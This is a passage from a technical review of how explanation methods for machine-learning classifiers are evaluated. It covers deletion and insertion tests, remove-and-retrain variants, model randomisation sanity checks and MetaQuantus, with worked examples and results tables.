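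**Group size.** Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model for every explanation, while removing them in groups of 224 would take only 224. Larger groups save computation but hide differences in how explanations rank the features within a group. In the example above, removing two features at a time would give P and Q identical curves, because both rank features 1 and 2 in the top half. Very small groups can also mislead, because changing a few pixels can sometimes change a model's prediction without removing anything a person would consider important.

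Common **replacement values** are zero, the dataset average, random noise and a blur. Which value is suitable depends on the data. For example, handwritten digits usually have a black background, so setting background pixels to zero changes nothing. Tomsett and colleagues tested explanation methods on a classifier of small colour photographs. Gradient×input came first when they replaced pixels with the dataset average, but SHAP came first when they used random colours. They suspect that the average removes edges poorly. Painting every pixel along an edge one colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves the edge in place.

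*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods for an ImageNet classifier and tried 11 replacement values. The methods' deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement value. The paper also showed that this can happen with a simple model. Suppose a model returns 3x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. Setting x<sub>1</sub> to zero lowers the output to 5 and setting x<sub>2</sub> to zero lowers it to 3, so an attribution should rank feature 2 first. If we subtract 1 from a feature instead of setting it to zero, the outputs are 5 and 7, so feature 1 should rank first.

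In general, replacing features with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, such as gradient×input and Integrated Gradients. When the replacement shifts every feature by a similar amount, only the weights matter. Picard and colleagues give a proof for added noise that is positive on average, and conclude that it favours methods that return the weights. Their proof seems to have the order backwards, since positive noise on a feature with a large positive weight raises the output. Even so, the best order depends on the replacement value.

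**Order of removal.** In the experiment by Tomsett and colleagues, removing the least important features first, instead of the most important, roughly reversed the ranking of the methods. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, was then among the best. It gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those with the average removes little that the model could use.

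Gradient×input and SHAP did worse than a random order in this test. Both give some pixels negative scores, and the signed ranking removed the most negative pixels first. Removing them should raise the output, but the model's confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so the output could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat the random order.

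**Stopping point.** A test can stop after removing a fixed share of the features, when the prediction changes, or when no features are left. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods and found that the output fell by far the fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, then levelled off. An evaluator who stops early would therefore rate this method much higher than one who continues. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool a model, and notes that the other two methods did not have this problem.

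**Area or correlation.** Instead of the area, an evaluator can compute the correlation between the attributions and the falls in the output, which depends on the size of the attributions and not only their order. When zeros replace the removed features, removing them in P's order lowers the output by 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0. The correlation is 0.86 if P's attributions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and 0.98 if they are 6, 2, 1 and 0. The area is 0.175 in both cases.

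### How far settings can change a comparison

An evaluator who knows all this can choose the settings that produce the desired winner. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far this can go while using only settings that are common in the literature. They compared three methods: Saliency, which uses the model's gradient; KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works for any model; and LRP, which passes the output back through the network's layers to the input. The data came from four image collections:

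| Dataset | Content | Model | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 1,000 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | LeNet | 1,000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | LeNet | 500 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | ResNet18 | 100 |

There were three group sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise and a blur), and normalisation on or off, which makes 18 combinations. The score was always the area under the deletion curve. If the normalisation preserved the order of the attributions, it could not affect this score, so only nine combinations could give different scores.

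On MNIST, switching the replacement from uniform noise to a blur changed which of three methods scored best, from Saliency to LRP. LRP improved from 25.19 to 19.31, while Saliency worsened from 20.23 to 22.96 and KernelSHAP from 23.94 to 24.87.

The researchers then searched for the combinations that most favoured each method over the other two. The table shows which method came first, beginning with the standard settings.

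| Dataset | Standard settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring Saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, the choice of settings could put any of the three methods first. On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first each time, but the search could still make its lead look negligible. With the standard settings, Saliency scored 124.93 and LRP 129.61. With the settings that favoured KernelSHAP, all three methods scored between 74.21 and 74.93.

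Wickstrøm and colleagues also looked for the settings that gave each method its own best score. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, though part of that drop is probably due to using fewer removal steps. Scores this far above 1 cannot be average probabilities, so they appear to be sums over the steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which makes 28 steps with groups of 28 pixels but only 14 with groups of 56, so doubling the group size would roughly halve the score even if the curve kept the same shape. The changes in ranking are better evidence of the settings' effect because they compare methods with the same settings.

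### Ranking methods across many settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator runs the test with every allowed combination of settings and ranks the M methods each time, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest. The result for a method is its average rank divided by M:

(1/|A|) · Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> R(a)/M

where A is the set of allowed combinations and R(a) is the method's rank with combination a. Because a low area is good, a low result is good too. With three methods, the possible values range from 0 to 0.67.

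| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Saliency won on three of the four datasets with the standard settings, but now comes last on all of them. The ImageNet result is especially surprising, because Saliency was first in every ImageNet comparison in the previous table. An average rank of 0.41 means other methods must have beaten it with many of the allowed settings. The search looked for a large margin over the other two methods combined, not for a setting where a method comes first, so the ImageNet ranking was probably less stable than the search suggests.

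LRP's overall lead over KernelSHAP is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31. The three ranks for each dataset should add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91, which is a reason for some caution about the published figures.

The remedy makes it harder to pick one convenient setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to allow. Suppose we allow replacement with zeros and with a blur in the example with P and Q. Each attribution wins one test, and both get 0.25. We then add replacement with the dataset average. Many image models receive standardised inputs, where the average is zero, so this test repeats the one with zeros. P now wins two tests out of three and gets 0.17, while Q gets 0.33.

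Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set of settings could make manipulation easier. They add that the result depends on which methods are included and can't be compared between tasks, and that the computation required grows quickly with the number of settings. Ranks also discard the size of the differences, so a negligible win counts as much as a large one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

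A deletion test assumes that the output falls because the model has lost information. The output may also fall because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect using an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first model failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

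This is a bigger problem because it affects some explanations more than others. Gipiškis and Kurasova point out that a method could get a good score by selecting features whose removal makes the image look especially unnatural, even if the model did not rely on them.

Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without making the input too unusual. They measured information removal by how far the model's raw outputs fell, and unusualness by the distance to the most similar training image in the model's internal representation. None of the existing replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information also produced more unusual inputs. Even when a replacement covered the whole image, the model confidently predicted some class in most cases, so a patch that looks empty to us can still affect the model's prediction.

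When Picard and colleagues changed the replacement, the ranking from the insertion test was much more stable than the one from deletion, at least on their main model. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution inputs, because the test begins with a fully replaced image. They think it rewards methods that restore a normal-looking image in as few steps as possible. If so, the insertion score is more reliable than the deletion score but not more valid.

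### Correlated features and interactions

When two features carry the same information, removing one of them may hardly affect the output. Suppose a model's score gains 4 if feature A, feature B or both are present, and another 3 if feature C is present, so the score with all three is 7. Removing the features in the order A, B, C gives the curve 7, 3, 0, with a mean of 3.3. The order C, A, B gives 4, 4, 0, with a mean of 2.7. A lower mean is better in the deletion test, so the attribution that ranks C first scores better, even though A and B together contribute more.

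The opposite problem occurs when features affect the output only in combination. In the hypothetical credit model from the first section, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, and late payments add 3. The following table shows the results of a deletion test for three possible rankings.

| Ranking | Log-odds after each removal | Mean |
|---|---|---|
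| History, use, late payments | 3, 3, 0 | 2.0 |
| Late payments, history, use | 4, 0, 0 | 1.3 |
| History, late payments, use | 3, 0, 0 | 1.0 |

The first ranking accurately reflects what correcting each factor alone would achieve, but it has the worst score. Once credit history has been removed, removing credit use has no further effect. The best-scoring ranking puts one of these two factors first and the other last, although the model treats them identically. The problem comes from testing a single order of removal, so a better replacement value would not fix it.

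### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with out-of-distribution inputs. The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Since the new model has seen such images in training, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative. Lower accuracy therefore means a better score for the explanation method.

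The first test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy still fell fairly quickly as features were removed without retraining, so the ranking looked much better than it was. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features (75%) had been removed.

On three large image datasets, the basic methods tested, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy versions of an attribution, did far better.

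One drawback of ROAR is that it requires training many models. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets with five levels of removal, and trained five models in each case, for a total of 1,350. ROAR also scores an explanation method as a whole, so we can't use it to judge whether one particular explanation is good.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a retrained model, while the attribution explains the original one. If the original model uses only one of two correlated features, a faithful attribution will give the other no importance. Once the first is removed, the retrained model can learn to use the second, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR then gives a correct explanation a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy, and recommend testing several levels of removal to detect this. This helps when the ranking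 eventually reaches all the redundant features, but the test still partly measures what information the data contain. It is therefore less suitable for evaluators who want explanations that are true to the model, as described in the previous section.

### Filling the gaps more carefully

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in retraining. Suppose a model classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right side. A good attribution marks the object, so the evaluator blanks it out and trains a new model on the altered images. The new model can still use the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

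They express this using mutual information I, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. For the class C, the altered image x′ and the mask M, which records the removed pixels,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the removed area. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the removed area is plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and all the information in the shape counts towards the result.

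Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes the removed area hard to recognise by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding some noise. They found that different removal orders then produced more consistent rankings. They could also skip retraining without changing the results much, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

Another variant, Eval-X, trains a single substitute model on images with pixels removed at random, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes. Because the removal is random, the model learns to handle missing pixels without learning to associate the shape of a gap with a class. However, the evaluation still tests this substitute rather than the model being explained.

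Filling gaps realistically can also make a faithful attribution score badly. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them, so a faithful attribution marks the snow. If the evaluator removes the snow and lets a generative model fill the gap, the model will probably add more snow, so the classifier's output stays the same and the attribution looks wrong. They instead propose filling the gap from an image optimised to bring the classifier's last internal layer close to zero, which should represent missing information for that particular classifier. This gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange inputs than existing replacements did. However, the optimisation may not find the best possible image, and each classifier needs its own.

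Recent work has also raised doubts about ROAR and ROAD themselves. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they presented in an updated version in 2026, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds without looking at the model. One removed scattered random pixels and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. After retraining, the accuracies were:

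| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The rectangle scores much better on ROAR, although neither explanation contains any information about the model. It scores better because it destroys more of the picture. A model can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a bird that has been completely covered.

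Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps, which makes the removed areas more compact. This improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. They argue, correctly, that blurring cannot add information about the model, so a better score isn't evidence of a more informative explanation. But blurring could make existing information easier to use, for instance by removing noise from the ranking, so the comparison with the random rectangle is stronger evidence. They don't advise against ROAR, but recommend reporting how blurry the attribution maps are along with the scores.

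### Separating the effect of the replacement value

Another repair keeps the original model and tries to cancel the influence of the replacement value. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) do this in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* with a score called symmetric relevance gain. They run the test twice, once removing the least important features first and once removing the most important first, and subtract the second area from the first. If a replacement value lowers every output by 0.1, both areas fall by 0.1 and the difference stays the same. They report that this led to consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies and resolved the disagreement.

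Picard and colleagues could not confirm this. They computed the score for 12 explanation methods with 10 replacement values, and the rankings were as unstable as those from insertion or deletion alone. They think the earlier test lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. Subtraction can cancel damage that affects both runs equally, but it can't be expected to help when a replacement destroys some features more thoroughly than others, as in the example with P and Q.

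A more favourable result comes from Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They subtract the deletion area from the insertion area and, following common practice, use zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion. To check how much this matters, they also scored three methods on one image classifier with the same replacement in both tests:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
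|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The scores changed considerably, but the ranking did not. With only three methods, this is limited evidence that rankings are stable in general. The gap between RISE and Integrated Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with a blur, so another method with similar scores could easily have changed places with one of them.

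Ra-NEM's lead is also less informative than it looks, because Ra-NEM is the researchers' own neural network, trained to produce attributions with good insertion and deletion scores using these same three replacements. A high score shows that the training worked, but it is evidence of faithfulness in a broader sense only as far as we trust the metric, as the paper's title acknowledges. Ra-NEM also did well in a test of how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes, but that test replaces pixels with zeros too. A replacement not used in training would have been a harder test.

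### One name, several programs

Even when two evaluators agree on all these settings, their software may compute different things. According to the Quantus paper, researchers often do not publish their code, and some papers leave out a metric's mathematical definition or the settings they used, so anyone who reimplements the metric has to supply the missing details. Different metrics can also share a name, as with sufficiency in the previous section. Tomsett and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a correlation computed by removing single pixels, whereas Bhatt and colleagues use it for a metric that removes sets of features.

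Something as simple as "the area under the deletion curve" leaves room for interpretation. With zeros, the curves in the first example start at 0.9. A program could return any of the following:

| Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the outputs after each removal | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Mean of those outputs | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Mean including the original output | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Area under straight lines between the points, with the horizontal axis from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 0.35 |

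P scores better than Q in every row, so the choice doesn't change their ranking as long as both scores come from the same library. But someone who compares P's 0.275 from one library with Q's 0.25 from another would choose Q.

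## Testing a metric before relying on it

Fixed settings and well-documented software make a score repeatable, but the metric may still rate a worthless explanation as highly as a good one. The table lists four checks for this problem that evaluators can run before they use the metric, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | What it takes | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
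|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Scoring a few uninformative explanations | The metric separates the tested explanations from these controls. | An explanation can score as well without any information about the model. |
| Model randomisation | Explaining a scrambled copy of the model | The explanation depends on what the model learned. | The explanation ignores what the model learned, or the comparison was badly set up. |
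| MetaQuantus | Dozens of repeated evaluations | Scores stay stable after small changes and react to large ones. | The metric is unreliable for this model and data, or the large changes had no reason to affect it. |
| Known-answer tests | Building models whose correct attributions are known | The metric prefers the correct attribution in these cases. | The metric overlooks a particular kind of error. |

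### Uninformative controls

A random attribution gives each feature a random number, and a uniform attribution gives every feature the same number. For images, evaluators can also use an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. If one of these controls scores about as well as a real explanation, that score is no evidence that the explanation describes the model.

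Random attributions also make scores easier to interpret. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score based on rank correlation to evaluate explanations of many models. On California house price data, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71, but on wine data they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. Random attributions scored about 0.00, so even the low scores for wine were well above chance.

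The chance level is not always zero. If a localisation metric measures how much of the attribution falls inside an object's outline, and the object fills 60% of the photograph, a uniform attribution will score 0.6. An explanation that scores 0.65 on that photograph is only slightly better than chance.

Uniform attributions can also expose problems in the software. In a deletion test, they give no order for removing pixels, so the program has to break the ties, perhaps by removing pixels row by row from the top. Faithfulness correlation is undefined for them because all sets of the same size have the same total attribution. Some programs may return zero, and others may leave the input out of the average without warning.

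Scoring an edge detector tests whether a metric rewards explanations for looking plausible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that an edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to that of some explanation methods. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, in the experiment described in the previous section, an edge detector was among the best methods. A method can therefore do well on that test without getting any information from the model. The edge detector may still have been right about those images, because many classifiers rely on edges.

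A control should resemble the explanations it is compared with. A smooth attribution map could beat pixel-by-pixel noise just because it is smooth, much as the random rectangle beat scattered pixels on ROAR in the test by Song and colleagues. The attribution map of a different image is a stricter control because it has similar smoothness and a similar range of values. However, that map may still mark roughly the right place if most photographs have their subject in the centre, so it is best to use both kinds of control.

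### How large a gap to ask for

You can estimate the gap by scoring the explanation method and the control on the same inputs and subtracting one score from the other for each input. This example uses invented comprehensiveness scores for eight inputs, and each random score is the average over 20 random attributions.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
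| Method | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.105 |
| Difference | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.160 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.158, which divided by the square root of 8 gives a standard error of 0.056. For eight inputs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.03 to 0.29. The method probably beats random attributions, but its lead could be anything from negligible to large. With 100 inputs and the same standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.19.

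At a minimum, the interval should exclude zero. This only shows that a gap exists, and with thousands of inputs even a trivial gap would pass, so comparing the gap with the largest one possible is also useful. When there are only a few features, the evaluator can find the best score by trying every rationale of the permitted length. If the best score averaged 0.505 in the example, the method would have achieved a gap of 0.16 out of a possible 0.40, or 40%.

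The interval covers only variation between inputs. Retraining the model could change the gap, and near-duplicate inputs make the interval too narrow. If a method does not beat the control, the problem may be the method rather than the metric. If several quite different methods all fail, the more likely causes are the metric, too few inputs or, as in the results of DeYoung and colleagues, a weak model.

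### The model randomisation test

An explanation can score better than random noise and still depend little on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in 2018. In the model randomisation test, the evaluator explains the model's output for one input, replaces the model's parameters with random ones, explains the new output for the same input, and measures how similar the two explanations are. In the data randomisation test, the evaluator trains a second model on the same data with shuffled labels and compares explanations of the two models. If the explanation for a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

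Both tests evaluate explanation methods using a similarity score, which is itself a metric of explanation quality. Researchers have since examined the model randomisation test more closely than most other metrics, and its history shows how a metric based on a sensible idea can give misleading scores.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large ImageNet classifier and smaller networks for digits and clothing. They randomised each network's parameters layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared explanations at every stage. Explanations from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight regions, changed considerably. Explanations hardly changed with Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The researchers concluded that methods that fail the test can't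 help with tasks that depend on the model, such as debugging.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient×input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The explanations for one photograph still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random parameters. The rank correlation of the attributions' absolute values reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation of their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

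### What later critics found

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) summarises several problems with the test. The original version rescaled each explanation by its smallest and largest values. These can vary almost arbitrarily between methods, so a single extreme pixel can affect the comparison. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for and against the output.

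**The similarity measure.** Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the test favours noisy explanations. One of its similarity measures, SSIM, compares two images patch by patch, and one of the terms it multiplies together is

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C)

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two patches, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of about zero, so SSIM is close to its minimum, which counts as an excellent result.

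Rank correlation and ordinary correlation have the same weakness. Suppose the explanations before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.6. If we add independent noise to both, with the same variance as the explanations, the correlation falls to 0.3. The method now seems to depend more on the model, although the noise has only made it worse. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the explanation. This matters because the gradients of deep networks often resemble noise.

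**The order of randomisation.** When the evaluator randomises only the top layers, the lower layers are unchanged. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so a faithful explanation should give the grass no importance before or after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that weak signals match strong ones after randomisation. With equal numbers of both, and strong signals five times as large, that chance is about 6%.

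Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones and the explanation hardly changed. A faithful explanation should hardly change in this case, but it would fail the test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the test's result also depends on the data. They repeated the test on tasks they designed, such as one where a model could learn to recognise either a shape or a digit. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

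Binder and colleagues had another reason to distrust this test's rankings. Guided Backpropagation did poorly in it on ImageNet. But when they replaced the most important regions with blurred ones and measured how far the output fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed several gradient methods. This conflict does not establish which test is right, since the choice of replacement can also change a ranking. The argument about noise is stronger because it doesn't rely on any other faithfulness metric.

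Binder and colleagues accept the original idea that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they recommend using the test only to check whether the explanations change. A method whose explanations change more is not necessarily better.

### Revised tests and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two revisions of MPRT. One, Smooth MPRT, averages the explanations of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removes some of the noise. On two ImageNet models, this only slightly reduced the largest difference in SSIM between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other.

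Their other revision, Efficient MPRT, randomises the whole model at once and compares the complexity of the explanations:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation after randomisation, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. A positive score means the explanation became more complex, which the researchers expect of a faithful method. Calculating the score doesn't require choosing a similarity measure and takes only two explanations per input.

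However, entropy ignores where in an explanation the values occur, so Efficient MPRT could return zero even if all the important pixels had moved. Efficient MPRT also didn't always rank a random attribution last; in some experiments GradCAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP ranked lower, though by small margins. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues add that every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if we treat the test as a yes-or-no question.

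Researchers still use model randomisation, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and uses it as a complementary check. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it studies, the rank correlation between explanations before and after randomisation was about 1.00. A result this extreme is still informative, because it suggests that the explanations hardly depend on the model's learned parameters.

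Less extreme results can be hard to interpret. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on an image classifier with built-in explanations, randomised all the parameters and used several measures to compare the explanations of 28 images before and after. Lower scores mean the explanations changed more, and the scores expected by chance are about 0 for rank correlation and 0.10 for overlap.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
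|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE's explanations before and after were nearly the same by cosine similarity but had nothing in common by the other two measures. This can happen when all the attributions are similar in size. For example, the attributions (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −1. We also shouldn't rely on the ranks alone, because in a nearly flat map they may reflect differences too small to matter.

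Given these problems, the most defensible version of the test randomises every layer, keeps the signs of the attributions, and reports several similarity measures, each with its chance level. Sarpong and Commey consider passing necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

Randomisation can also provide a control for other metrics. The evaluator computes an attribution from the randomised copy and scores it as if it explained the original model. A faithfulness metric should generally give this attribution a lower score than the original model's. If it doesn't, the scores may depend on something that both attributions take from the input, such as edges.

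### MetaQuantus

MetaQuantus, a framework that Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores how reliable a metric is. It makes minor changes, which leave the predicted class the same, and disruptive changes, which alter it. A good metric's scores and rankings should stay about the same after a minor change, and its scores should be clearly worse after a disruptive one.

The framework applies minor and disruptive changes to the input and, separately, to the model. For example, a minor change to an image adds random noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one adds noise between 0 and 1. The framework changes the model by multiplying the model's parameters by random numbers that average 1, which vary very little for a minor change and a lot for a disruptive one.

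The result has four components, each between 0 and 1, where 1 is best:

| Component | Type of change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IAC<sub>NR</sub> | Minor | The average p-value from a statistical test of whether the scores have changed |
| IAC<sub>AR</sub> | Disruptive | One minus the average p-value from the same test |
| IEC<sub>NR</sub> | Minor | The share of cases where an explanation method keeps its rank |
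| IEC<sub>AR</sub> | Disruptive | The share of cases where the score gets worse |

IAC stands for intra-consistency, which looks at one method's scores, and IEC for inter-consistency, which looks at rankings. NR and AR stand for noise resilience and adversary reactivity. The meta-consistency score, MC, is the average of all four. For Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, the result on ImageNet when changing the input was

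(0.515 + 1.000 + 0.719 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774

With changes to the model, it was 0.623, so the overall average was 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation averaged only 0.480, and none of the ten metrics reached 1. The following table shows the components for several metrics with changes to the input.

| Metric | IAC<sub>NR</sub> | IAC<sub>AR</sub> | IEC<sub>NR</sub> | IEC<sub>AR</sub> | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
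| Pixel-Flipping | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Complexity (entropy) | 0.221 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.122 | 0.534 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.023 | 0.600 |
| Pointing-Game | 0.868 | 0.102 | 0.935 | 0.026 | 0.483 |

The components are more informative than their average. The ImageNet experiment ranked three explanation methods, so a method would keep its rank by chance a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.329, which is no better than chance, even though the changes were too small to affect the predicted class. An evaluator should not use this metric with these settings to choose between methods for a single image.

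Pointing-Game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the object's outline. Its rankings were stable, but it hardly reacted when the researchers disrupted the input. They suspect the outlines are often so large that even a poor explanation hits them. Testing the metric on a uniform attribution reveals the same problem with much less work.

Readers can also easily misread the fact that no metric reached 1. If a minor change moves scores up and down at random, the p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Most metrics had an IAC<sub>NR</sub> close to 0.5, as we would expect if minor changes had no systematic effect. With an IAC<sub>NR</sub> of about 0.5, a metric can reach at most about 0.875 overall, and it can get closer to 1 only if minor changes leave its scores almost completely unaffected, as they often did for Pointing-Game.

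### Why a reliable metric may not be valid

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. This also applies to other reliability checks, such as the one Tomsett and colleagues borrowed from psychometrics to test whether a metric ranks methods consistently across images.

In the MetaQuantus results, for example, the original model randomisation test averaged 0.697 on ImageNet, almost the same as Pixel-Flipping's 0.698 and higher than the other eight metrics. But Binder and colleagues showed that pure noise does very well in that test, so it is fairly consistent in favouring noisy explanations.

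In their 2024 experiments, Hedström, Weber and colleagues used MetaQuantus to compare the original randomisation test with revised versions in 16 combinations of models, data and explanation methods. The original never ranked first, but each revised version scored below it in four combinations, often by small margins. These results are evidence that the revisions improved reliability, but they can't show whether a rise in entropy is a good sign of faithfulness.

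The assumption that scores should get worse after a disruptive change is also doubtful. An explanation can correctly describe how a damaged model behaves. A valid faithfulness metric could then give that explanation a high score, and MetaQuantus would count this against the metric. The assumption is even more doubtful for robustness. Max-Sensitivity's scores changed clearly when the researchers disrupted the input, but got worse in only 2% of cases. This may mean that explanations of the disrupted images were more stable, which Max-Sensitivity should detect.

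Hedström and colleagues advise judging the results in the context of the experiment, and they tested only image classifiers. The framework requires a lot of computation. The published ImageNet results used two strengths of change, each applied in two places, with five random changes of each type and three repetitions, for a total of 60 extra evaluations per explanation method.

### Testing a metric with known answers

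To get evidence that a metric is valid, we need cases where we know the correct attribution. The simplest approach is to write a model by hand and check whether the metric scores the correct attribution better than damaged versions of it. For example, the model could be 4x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>, where all three inputs are 1 and zero represents a missing feature. Setting the features to zero one at a time lowers the output by 4, 2 and 1, so these are the correct attributions. The table compares them with two wrong ones.

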